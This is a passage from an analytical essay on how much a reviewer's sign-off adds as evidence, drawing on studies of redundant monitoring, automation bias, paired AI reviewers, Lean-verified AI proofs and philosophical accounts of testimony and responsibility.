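People tend to work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call "social loafing." If two pharmacists each rely on the other to catch errors, both may check less carefully, and their two sign-offs could be worth little more than one from a pharmacist who works alone.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), the psychologist Dietlind Cymek had people monitor an automated process, alone or with a partner, while they did other tasks. Partners who expected only the team's results to count checked the automation less often and found 25 per cent fewer of its failures than people working alone. Their combined results were no better than one person's. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pair caught more failures than a single person.

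*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two earlier aviation studies that support the same conclusion. In both, two-person teams detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did.

Cymek's 2024 experiments show that having a partner doesn't always reduce effort. Participants searched noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E among similar letters. In the first experiment, 60 people worked alone or as the first or second inspector in a pair, and neither inspector saw the other's marks. Inspectors in pairs searched for as long as people working alone. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets, and pairs found 71 per cent when Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors. If we ignore false alarms, which were rare, approval by one person would have a likelihood ratio of about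 1.7, and approval by both inspectors in a pair about 3.4.

In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a colleague. Cymek had scripted the marks to be perfect for the first three-quarters of the images and to miss every target in the rest. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference from first inspectors was statistically significant. When the marks stopped, second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone, and pairs still found 67 per cent.

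A second reviewer seems to check less when the first has a reliable record. Cymek describes a document-checking experiment in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a very reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. In a simulated chemical plant, where people also had other tasks, second inspectors who saw a reliable colleague's ratings checked much less, though pairs still caught more defects than people working alone. A busy pharmacist's second check may therefore add less after an excellent colleague than after a careless one.

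A machine can have a similar effect. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to search images of circuit boards for defects. Half of them believed that a robot had inspected the boards first, and saw its marks. The marks were perfect until the last quarter of the images, where five defects were left unmarked. People who saw the marks found an average of 3.3 of those five, while people working alone found 4.2. If we ignore false alarms, that would lower the likelihood ratio of a person's approval from about 6.5 to 2.9.

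Yet both groups spent about the same time searching, uncovered about the same area of each board, and rated their own effort similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who followed the robot looked at the defects without paying full attention. The result is based on only five defects, but it suggests that the time spent on a check is not a reliable measure of its quality. If a hospital records how many minutes a pharmacist spends on a table already screened by an AI, it might see no change even as more errors get through.

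### Chains of approval

Sometimes the later signers never look at the work. Suppose the pharmacist checks a table and initials it, the chief pharmacist signs because the pharmacist did, and a medicines committee signs because the chief pharmacist did. If the pharmacist catches half of all wrong tables, the three signatures together have a likelihood ratio of 2, the same as the pharmacist's alone.

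The extra signatures can even leave the nurse with weaker evidence. If the pharmacist relaxes because two more people will sign, and now catches only 20 per cent of wrong tables, the ratio for all three signatures falls to 1.25. In Cymek's second experiment, first inspectors who knew that a colleague would see their marks didn't relax, and if anything searched slightly longer than people working alone. But a pharmacist who knows that the chief pharmacist reads only the initials doesn't have that reason to be careful.

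A later signature from the chief pharmacist can add evidence that a table is correct if the chief pharmacist refuses to sign tables from careless colleagues. But the signature adds nothing once the nurse knows which colleagues the chief pharmacist trusts, as with a pharmacist who has vetted the software.

The nurse has a harder problem if she sees only the last signature. Pilditch and colleagues add a third friend, Danny, who hears from Alex and Jessie and then gives the listener his own forecast. They assume Danny predicts a storm 70 per cent of the time when both friends do, half the time when they disagree, and 30 per cent when neither does. With these figures, Danny's prediction of a storm raises the listener's confidence from 50 per cent to only about 57, whereas hearing from both friends directly would raise it to 76 or 82.

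The result is 57 per cent whether or not Alex and Jessie used the same weather report, because Danny treats their forecasts the same way in both cases. Pilditch and colleagues point out that probability theory can't supply the figures for Danny. Someone has to know, or assume, how he turns what he hears into a forecast. Similarly, the nurse can't tell what the committee's signature is worth until she knows how the committee responds to the signatures beneath its own. If the committee would stop a table that the pharmacist had refused to sign, its signature at least conveys the pharmacist's approval.

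### Adding a second AI reviewer

AI models can now provide extra reviews cheaply, which makes it easier to measure how much two reviewers overlap. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) reported an experiment with 30 pieces of AI-written work: computer code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written them, and each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. The reviewers included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and new sessions of the same Claude model.

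In the main comparison, one Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both reviews found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7 per cent. Two Claude reviews together found 64, or 42.7 per cent, the same number as one GPT-5.4 review.

| Reviews combined | Planted errors found | Ratio if no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Two by Claude | 42.7% | 1.7 |
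| One by Claude, one by GPT-5.4 | 56.7% | 2.3 |
| One each by Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.0% | 2.4 |

(The ratios are only illustrative, since every piece of work contained errors and the reviewers listed problems instead of approving or rejecting it.)

Together, the two different models found 85 errors. Two reviewers with the same detection rates but unrelated misses would have found about 96. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, added only two more, leaving 63 that none of the three found. Some kinds of error were hard for both Claude and GPT-5.4. Across all their reviews, they found about half of the factual errors, but GPT-5.4 found only about a quarter of the places where the work overlooked its practical context, and Claude found 13 per cent.

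Song's results don't show that the improvement came from using a different model. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Pairing it with Claude found only slightly more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews did, and the difference could be due to chance. The main comparison also used Claude's best run. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 45 to 57 per cent of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30 to 43 per cent. A program scored which planted errors each review had found, and Song didn't check the scoring by hand. A partial test on another dataset neither confirmed nor contradicted the main result.

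The experiment didn't include human reviewers, so a hospital can't use its percentages to estimate how many errors two pharmacists would miss. People differ from one another in other ways than AI models do, and they can relax when they know that a colleague is checking. But Knight and Leveson found that people also make some of the same mistakes, even when they work separately. So it is reasonable to expect that a second pharmacist would usually add more if trained differently from the first, but would still miss some of the same errors. To find out how many, the hospital would have to give both pharmacists the same wrong tables and count the ones that neither caught.

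## Must the reviewer understand the work?

A pharmacist could compare every cell of the dosing table with a published formula without knowing why the formula works. If a program made the comparison for him, he could approve the table without understanding any of it. We can see what his approval would then lack by looking at mathematics, where a program can check one part of a proof completely and leave the rest to people.

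### What a proof checker certifies

To use the proof checker Lean, a person or, increasingly, an AI writes definitions, a theorem statement and a proof in its formal language. Lean's core, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If the kernel accepts the proof, the encoded statement follows, no matter who wrote the proof or whether anyone has read it. The kernel can have bugs, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions one that affected the kernel's soundness. But most of the post is about what people still have to check.

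The reviewer must first decide whether the encoded statement is the intended one. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, but still accepts the two lines as a well-formed statement.

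People tend to notice a mistake that makes a statement false, because nobody can prove the statement, but they may miss one that makes it weaker or empty. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* gives an example from work by Bastounis and colleagues. In Lean, the greatest lower bound of an empty set is 0 by default, so a theorem can appear to describe an object that doesn't exist.

Just reading the statement can be a large job. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's AI agents produced a Lean proof of the classification, about 43.1 million lines long, in 24 days. Nobody has to read most of those lines, but by the Xena blog's count, around 5,600 contain definitions that the statement depends on. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked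 the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

Xena considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If the list had left out a group, the theorem would be false and Lean would not accept any proof of it. But this reasoning doesn't rule out a definition that lets in too much, because the theorem would then be weaker but still true, and the proof could still pass.

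Sometimes the code doesn't state the advertised theorem. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena found that in around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A reviewer who only ran the code couldn't tell these cases from the rest.

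Suppose a reader knows that Lean has accepted a proof and is 90 per cent confident that the formal statement matches the headline claim. If a colleague runs the same file again, her confidence stays at 90 per cent. If another colleague compares the statement with the claim, and he catches 80 per cent of mismatches and wrongly objects to 5 per cent of faithful statements, his approval raises her confidence to about 97.7 per cent, even if he hasn't read any of the proof. A pharmacist's approval would have the same effect, given the same starting confidence and error rates.

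People also have to compare the formal proof with the written one, because an AI may prove the right theorem in Lean by a different route from the paper's. The certificate then shows that the theorem is true but not that the written argument is sound, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse the argument. OpenAI has retracted three of the October papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that an AI checker, without using a formal proof checker, found nontrivial mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. A theorem can still be true if its written proof contains a mistake, but readers can no longer rely on that proof to establish it.

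Bastounis and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation into Lean is faithful. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* concludes that a human must stay involved. The proof alone doesn't establish this, because it doesn't show that people do any better. But when a sentence is ambiguous, somebody has to say which reading the author meant. In a 2026 project that used AI to translate 26 textbooks into Lean, other AIs did most of the checking for meaning, and the result still contained many incorrect statements.

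Some projects now review the formal statement separately from its proof. In *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), reviewers compared each formal statement with its mathematical source and kept the final statements apart from the supporting proofs. A reviewer could then judge what Lean had to prove without retracing the AI agent's proof. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, an online collection of AI-formalised research, carries a notice that the kernel has checked the proofs but people still need to verify that the formalisations match the original papers.

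### An audit of ten OpenAI proofs

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal model had produced the arguments, people had prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model had then formalised the results in Lean. Over the following weeks, reviewers wrote 18 reports on the ten chapters. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined how much those reports establish.

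The project asked reviewers to state what they had checked, what they remained unsure of, and any conflicts of interest or substantial help from AI. Sienicki and Sienicki count something as a confirmed error only if there is a false statement, an invalid step, a violated assumption or a counterexample. If the manuscript skips a derivation that a reader could supply, they call that an omission. If a necessary step lacks enough justification, they call it an unresolved gap. If the reviewer didn't look deeply enough to judge either way, they record the verification as incomplete.

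By this standard, none of the main results has a confirmed substantive error, though the audit did have to correct one of its own reports. Chapter 6 is about quantum parallel repetition, or how quickly the chance of winning falls when players play many copies of a quantum game at once. An early report on the chapter objected that a condition in the proof was the wrong way round. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of losing into the probability of winning. The objection was reasonable for the formula the reviewer had read, but that formula wasn't in the manuscript, and the revised report withdrew the objection.

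That reviewer understood enough to find a fault in the altered formula, but raised a false alarm. A lost symbol could just as easily have hidden a real mistake, and understanding the mathematics wouldn't have helped unless the reviewer also checked the original page.

Chapter 8 remains the main reservation. Neither of the two reports on it found an error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because several steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki record the verification as incomplete instead of averaging the two recommendations. This is more useful to someone relying on the work than a bare approval, because it identifies the steps that nobody has vouched for.

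Sienicki and Sienicki don't claim that people have independently reproduced all ten proofs, that Lean has verified every claim in the volume, or that the 18 reports came from 18 independent reviewers. Three chapters have only one report each. The pair also wrote some of the material they assess, including the Chapter 6 report, and used AI to help write the article, so this isn't an outside assessment.

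Later research may be better evidence for some chapters' conclusions than the reports are. Chapter 7 shows that a standard problem about lattices (regular grids of points) is hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1/400), where n measures the size of the problem. A later paper proved the same for the much larger factor n^(1/8−ε), for any small positive ε. If the two papers use the same definitions, the later theorem implies the earlier one, so Chapter 7's conclusion would stand even if its proof had a flaw.

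For Chapter 4, a paper by another mathematician contains a counterexample to the same conjecture. This supports OpenAI's claim that the conjecture is false, but the paper gives only one pair of groups, while OpenAI's theorem gives infinitely many. The mathematician worked separately from OpenAI's project but had help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, so the paper is not independent of OpenAI's AI.

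### Two endorsements in November 2026

In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture about polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. A variable's influence measures how much changing it tends to change the polynomial's value. Under the conjecture, if such a polynomial has degree d and its value varies enough, some variable has an influence of at least 1 ÷ (a polynomial in d). If the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most inputs with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

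In early November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which it had found with its own research system and a non-public Anthropic model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and experts had gone through it and understood it. Four of those experts published an exposition, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), which organises the argument into four main steps and connects each with earlier work.

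Lean had already checked that the encoded statement follows, so the experts could add little evidence on that point. They could add more on whether it is the intended theorem, although the risk of a mismatch was smaller than with the classification of finite simple groups, because this conjecture fits in a sentence and uses standard notions. If the Lean version had misstated it, the exposition would still give mathematicians a proof of the conjecture in its usual form. The certificate and the exposition would fail for different reasons, so having both is better than having two certificates or two expositions.

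To keep the ideas clear, Blanc and colleagues settled for weaker exponents in their exposition, so it supports the conjecture but not the original's bound of roughly 1/d⁶. They also started from the AI's proof, so their check is of Goldman's second kind, in which a reviewer examines someone else's reasons instead of finding the answer separately. They used Anthropic's public models while preparing the exposition, but neither Anthropic nor Physical Superintelligence paid them.

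For OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, the statement being proved was the difficult part. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI announced a proof that a pure version of it exists as a well-defined mathematical object. A committee of five outside experts agreed to check the work. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were focusing on whether the Lean definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones, and whether the formal proof agreed with the informal treatment.

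According to a later statement by Douglas and colleagues, the committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Running Lean again could not have exposed the weakness, because Lean accepts any valid proof, even if the theorem is weaker than intended. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which is a serious fault but doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

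The experts who endorsed the Aaronson–Ambainis proof mainly added an explanation that other people can follow and test. The Yang–Mills committee established that the announced theorem was the one proved, which gave outsiders much more reason to believe the announcement. On 25 November the committee also released the remaining material OpenAI had sent, but it marked each item as unassessed, so the release isn't a further sign-off.

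### Arguments and authority

If an expert can follow a proof from start to finish, it shouldn't matter to her who wrote it. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates this with a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. Without other evidence, a listener should trust the geologist far more. If both then present equally good technical arguments, and the listener understands them and confirms the references, the geologist has at most a small advantage.

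In symbols, P(truth | argument, expert's belief) = P(truth | argument). An expert's belief is evidence because good arguments tend to persuade experts, so a listener can infer from it that a good argument probably exists. Once he has the argument itself, the belief adds little. Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that sometimes runs at night. If we learn that it is night, we should think the pavement more likely to be slippery, but if we already know the sprinkler is on, the time of day adds nothing.

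Yudkowsky admits that in practice nobody can do entirely without authority. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a step may take decades of experience. The listener must also be able to understand the argument, since otherwise it is only "impressive noises". Fewer of these limits apply to a formal proof than to most arguments, because checking its steps takes no experience.

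But the relying party usually hasn't inspected the argument. When a mathematician reads an AI's proof in full, she no longer needs to trust the AI, but everyone who takes her word for it depends on her. Likewise, the nurse with the dosing table relies fully on the pharmacist's competence because she hasn't seen his reasons.

Most people rely on someone else's word even for a proof certified in Lean. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the Xena blog's author to look at the 13 million lines of code. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the blogger declined to make claims about the proof until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

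Sometimes the expert hasn't inspected the argument either. Quantum parallel repetition, the subject of Chapter 6 in the audit, was one of Henry Yuen's favourite problems, and he had proved a weaker result in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen wrote that he hadn't yet found time to read OpenAI's proof but presumed it was correct, and he mentioned a reported Lean formalisation. A reader who already knew of the formalisation can therefore see that his opinion adds almost no further evidence. If he had written only that the proof was correct, that reader might have mistaken his opinion for independent evidence.

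### Procedure and understanding

On one view, a reliable procedure is enough. If Lean accepts only valid proofs, a clerk who runs it gives as good evidence about the steps as a professor would. Often there is no alternative to relying on such a procedure. The Lean code for the apparent proof of the Riemann Hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson was "pretty sure" it was a proof because it had a Lean certificate, although apparently no one had understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the problem for years and found much of the paper unclear.

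The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which exposes errors. They expected formal proofs that computer programs are correct to be too long and tedious for anyone to read. Such proofs would never go through this process, so they concluded that a computer's output saying a program was verified would deserve little confidence.

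This now looks wrong about whether the steps are valid, since few readers could match Lean's reliability over a thousand lines, let alone a million. But the Yang–Mills committee did what De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought only people could do. Its members knew what a Yang–Mills theory has to be, so they could see that the theorem fell short and devise tests that OpenAI hadn't supplied. A reviewer working through a fixed list of checks would have run those tests only if someone had put them on the list.

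Reviewers who understand a work may still be unable to check all of it, as the refereeing of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture shows. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. In 1998 Hales announced a proof that combined some 300 pages of text with very large computer calculations. *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of twelve referees. After several years they reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but couldn't check all of the calculations, and the editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005. By then Hales had started work on a formal version, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014.

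The referees' sign-off was still useful, partly because they specified what they had left unchecked. They could judge the strategy of the proof, but confirming its thousands of calculations required a procedure, because even an insightful person can't do that by reading.

STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, now requires evidence that authors understand their work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is because people can now use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. Every submission to the 2027 conference needs a video in which an author explains the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and how the authors overcame the main difficulties. The author must be visible, and may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk.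 Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

Besides the video, STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and responsible for the submission, limits each author to five papers, and makes submissions public with the authors' names. Authors must disclose substantive use of AI, and reviewers may use it too. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 at each of the two previous conferences.

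A correct theorem with a Lean certificate could fail STOC's video test, since STOC mainly wants to avoid talks by people who can't answer basic questions about their own papers. The video is modest evidence that a proof is correct. An author who has to explain how the proof gets past its main obstacle may discover that it doesn't. But people can understand their own argument well and still be wrong. In 2019 Aaronson blogged about an attempted proof of his conjecture. The proof later turned out to be fallacious, though its authors presumably could have given a good talk on it. A reviewer also can't ask a recording questions.

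Understanding the work makes a reviewer's sign-off better evidence only by helping the reviewer catch errors. Procedures can do some of this checking once someone has noticed a kind of error. For example, the audit method in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* now includes a search for traps like Lean's default value for the empty set, but someone had to understand the mathematics to recognise that trap the first time.

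### Work without a proof checker

Most professional work has nothing like Lean. A statistics package calculates a correct result for the data and the test it receives, but it can't check whether they are the ones the paper describes. An AI-written script might leave out some patients, or correct for multiple comparisons differently from the published plan. Simulation software likewise solves the model it is given, even if the boundary conditions are wrong.

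*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* suggests changing one assumption or data item at a time and rerunning the check. For example, if a result is supposed to depend on patients' kidney function, but the check still passes after someone scrambles the kidney data, the check didn't use that data. A reviewer can do this without following the calculation in detail, but must understand the claim to know which changes ought to matter. The method doesn't cover claims that no tool can express, or claims about the world that need fresh data.

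The gaps differ by field. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, reviewers in physics have to ask whether the modelling assumptions are sound and where the approximations hold. In biology, it matters more whether a result fits observation.

Physicists can test an AI on problems they have already solved. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how the physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected solved but unpublished problems, each about a day's work for a leading expert. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent of them. That is a good reason to take its answer to a new problem seriously, but a new problem has no known solution to check against, so a physicist who approves the answer has to judge the assumptions as well as the algebra.

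## Does taking responsibility for the work make a sign-off better evidence?

A pharmacist who initials a dosing table may mean only that he will answer for it if it harms someone. Some philosophers think that a person gives others a reason to believe a claim by taking responsibility for it. If they are right, the pharmacist's initials might give a nurse a reason to trust the doses that doesn't depend on how often he catches errors.

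### Giving one's word

Richard Moran defends this idea, called the assurance view of testimony, in *Getting Told and Being Believed*. Smoke is evidence of fire whether or not anyone wants it to be. But a person who says there is a fire openly takes responsibility for the truth of the statement, and Moran argues that this gives the listener a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Edward Hinchman, who holds a similar view, describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker. If the speaker didn't bother to find out whether the statement was true, the listener can complain of being let down.

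As Schmitt explains in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Moran holds that an assurance gives the listener some reason to believe, but a good reason only if the speaker is sincere and has taken proper care. Initials from a pharmacist who never opened the table would therefore give the nurse a bad reason.

Evidentialists reply that testimony supports a belief only by being evidence for it. Schmitt's criticism of Moran supports their case. When a speaker offers to take responsibility for a claim, he can only be offering to accept the consequences if he turns out to have been careless, because by then he has either checked the claim or he hasn't. Schmitt compares this to someone who flips a coin, asks a listener to believe a claim on heads and its opposite on tails, and promises to make up for any damage. The promise gives the listener no reason to think the coin is right.

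If a pharmacist approved tables by coin flip, his initials would have a likelihood ratio of 1, even if he were fully insured and sincerely accepted the blame. His accepting responsibility would give an injured patient someone to sue without giving the nurse any new evidence about the dose.

Eavesdroppers are another difficulty for the view. In an example of Jennifer Lackey's, Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair, and Earl overhears. Ben gave his word only to Kate, so perhaps only she can complain if he was careless. But if Earl knows as much about Ben's reliability as she does, he seems to have just as good a reason to believe the story. Moran answers that Earl gets a reason only because Ben was giving his word to somebody. Even if he is right, Kate seems to have no better evidence than Earl. An agency nurse who reads a table that the pharmacist signed for the hospital's own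 staff is in Earl's position. The pharmacist's initials should raise her confidence as much as theirs, provided she knows as much about him as they do.

Schmitt accepts that assurances can be ordinary evidence. A person who offers to take responsibility for a claim is probably confident of it, and confidence is a weak sign of truth. Someone who expects to be held responsible for a claim may also take more care before making it. In the pharmacist's case, both effects depend on whether he is more willing to sign correct tables than wrong ones.

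### Can an AI give its word?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an AI can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. A language model that has had only its initial training on text fails the first test, they argue. A model that developers have trained further to be correct may pass it, but still fails the second because nobody can sanction it. They add that people can use AI systems to produce assertions on their own behalf, which the paper calls proxy assertions. If the pharmacist adopts the software's table as his own statement, he counts as asserting it because the hospital can discipline him for it, but this doesn't change how likely the doses are to be right.

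Other philosophers doubt that a human proxy solves the problem. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the commitments people make in conversation are commitments to one another, so a chatbot's owner can't simply take them over. Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024) also rejects the proxy solution and classes chatbots as "proto-assertors", whose output falls between asserting and not asserting.

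Sparrow et al. argue that a machine's output can justify a belief only if a person accepts responsibility for it. If someone challenges the pharmacist about a dose and he can say only that the software produced it, they would say he has offered an excuse, not a justification. But they also discuss the philosopher Robert Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. Brandom allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two occur together. A nurse can make the same kind of inference from software with a good record, and a mathematician can make it from the proof checker Lean, even though nobody can punish the software or Lean.

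Sparrow et al. could answer that somebody has to observe the machine's record and vouch for the machine. They don't require this person to understand how it works, and it may be enough that someone with a history of sound judgement has watched it perform reliably. That is a sensible standard for choosing software. But it provides evidence about the software as a whole, which the nurse has whether or not the pharmacist signs this table.

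Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, proposes a separate category for what people learn from machines that talk. In "AI-testimony", an AI generates and delivers a statement with no other person directly involved, and the listener experiences it much as she would a human's statement. If the statement is true, she can gain knowledge from it without anyone having to treat the AI as a responsible agent. Responsibility stays with the many people who built and deployed the AI, and Freiman leaves open how to divide that responsibility among them. On this account, the nurse could learn a dose directly from the software. The pharmacist's signature gives her a particular person to hold responsible, but she may not need the signature to know the dose.

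### An expert's name on the text

Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's 2026 argument that it matters who wrote a text, even if the words would have been the same. Nobody has time to examine every paper, so readers need evidence about which ones are worth examining. An expert who has worked out an argument and chosen the words for it provides better evidence than one who has only given an AI's text "passive after-the-fact assent". This is because it is easy to let an approximate word stand when reading, and because experts respond to things in their subject that they couldn't list.

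A signature added at the end therefore restores little on Schwitzgebel's account. His claim is about which views deserve attention, not which are true, and a dosing table involves few choices of wording. But part of his argument still applies to the pharmacist, who can approve a finished 60-cell table without deciding any of the doses. If the pharmacist had written the table himself, he would have had to decide each dose, and any of those decisions might have made him notice a problem.

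In response to the post, Dale Miller argued that publication in the journal *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it may hardly matter whether the author is human. Another reader replied that papers in top journals vary widely, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees have. Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's words, but objected to making human authorship a condition of publication because editors have no public way to verify it and would have to rely on pledges and their own impressions. BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026) calls the worry about AI authorship a "pseudo-problem" that distracts editors from work they can do reasonably well.

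Schwitzgebel also assumes that human experts think better than language models, which is no longer a safe assumption in every field. One reader asked whether a solution to the Riemann hypothesis would still be worth reading if it came from an AI, and another pointed out that AI has already proved a mathematical conjecture.

### Holding people accountable

Experiments can test whether people check their work better when they must answer for it. The psychologist Linda Skitka measured how people behave with an automated aid when nobody has made them specially accountable. Her report for NASA, *Automation*, describes 80 students who tracked a target, watched gauges and followed a map in a simple flight simulation. Half had an aid that told them when to act. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

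The aid gave a wrong instruction six times, and the students followed it 3.9 times on average. When the aid worked properly, they responded correctly about 83 times out of 88. They were only about 1.4 times as likely to act on a correct instruction as on a wrong one. They also missed 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to report, compared with 0.2 for students who had no aid. Overall, though, students with the aid made more correct responses than those without it.

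In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used flight simulations to test whether accountability could reduce such errors. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) note in *Check the box!* that it did when people were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A later experiment with 52 students, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had a similar result. The students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors unless the experimenters had made them accountable.

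Experiments with newer systems give less reason for optimism. Kupfer and colleagues asked people (93 of them, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*) to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard that made some mistakes. Those who checked more chose more suitable applicants. Telling people the system could make errors led them to check more, but telling them they were responsible for the decision did not.

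Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested 96 physicians in four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after each diagnosis, and could then revise the diagnosis if the AI disagreed. The groups differed only in what they read about responsibility.

| What the physicians read | Correct final diagnoses |
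|---|---|
| Nothing about who was responsible | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Responsibility is shared equally | 49.6% |
| Cues about responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Full responsibility had no visible effect on accuracy, but the groups were so small that it could have raised or lowered accuracy by up to about nine points. The physicians who read nothing may also have assumed that they were responsible, as they would be at work. The drop with shared responsibility could be due to chance (p = 0.07), while the gain from the cues is unlikely to be.

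Some of that gain may have come from accepting good advice, so it doesn't measure how much better the physicians became at catching the AI's errors. The physicians who received the cues agreed with the AI more often and changed more diagnoses than those who read nothing. The cues also appeared only when a physician and the AI disagreed, so a physician who made the same mistake as the AI went straight on to the next case. A pharmacist who hasn't worked out a dose himself would have no answer to compare with the AI's.

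The older and newer results may differ because the studies made people accountable in different ways. Wilkins points out that an authority figure was present in earlier accountability studies. Kupfer and colleagues, and Liu and Wu, showed people a statement about responsibility on a screen. A pharmacist who expects his manager to go through his tables with him has a stronger reason to check them than one who routinely clicks "I accept responsibility".

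Stronger incentives have limits too. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when given payment and feedback, but still followed most of them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance even when they had an incentive to be accurate. People who must answer to someone may also try to please that person. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla warn in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that anticipating a third party's preferences can lead to worse decisions. If the hospital's managers are proud of their new software, a pharmacist may find it easier to defend a table he approved than one he sent back.

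### When a penalty makes a signature informative

A penalty gives the pharmacist a reason to check only if errors are discovered and traced to him. Suppose one table in 100 is wrong, a full check finds any error but takes effort he values at $10, and he loses $5,000 for each error traced to him. If every error he let through were traced to him, checking would save him an average of $50 a table. If only one in ten were, checking would save him $5, which is less than the $10 of effort, so he would do better to sign without reading.

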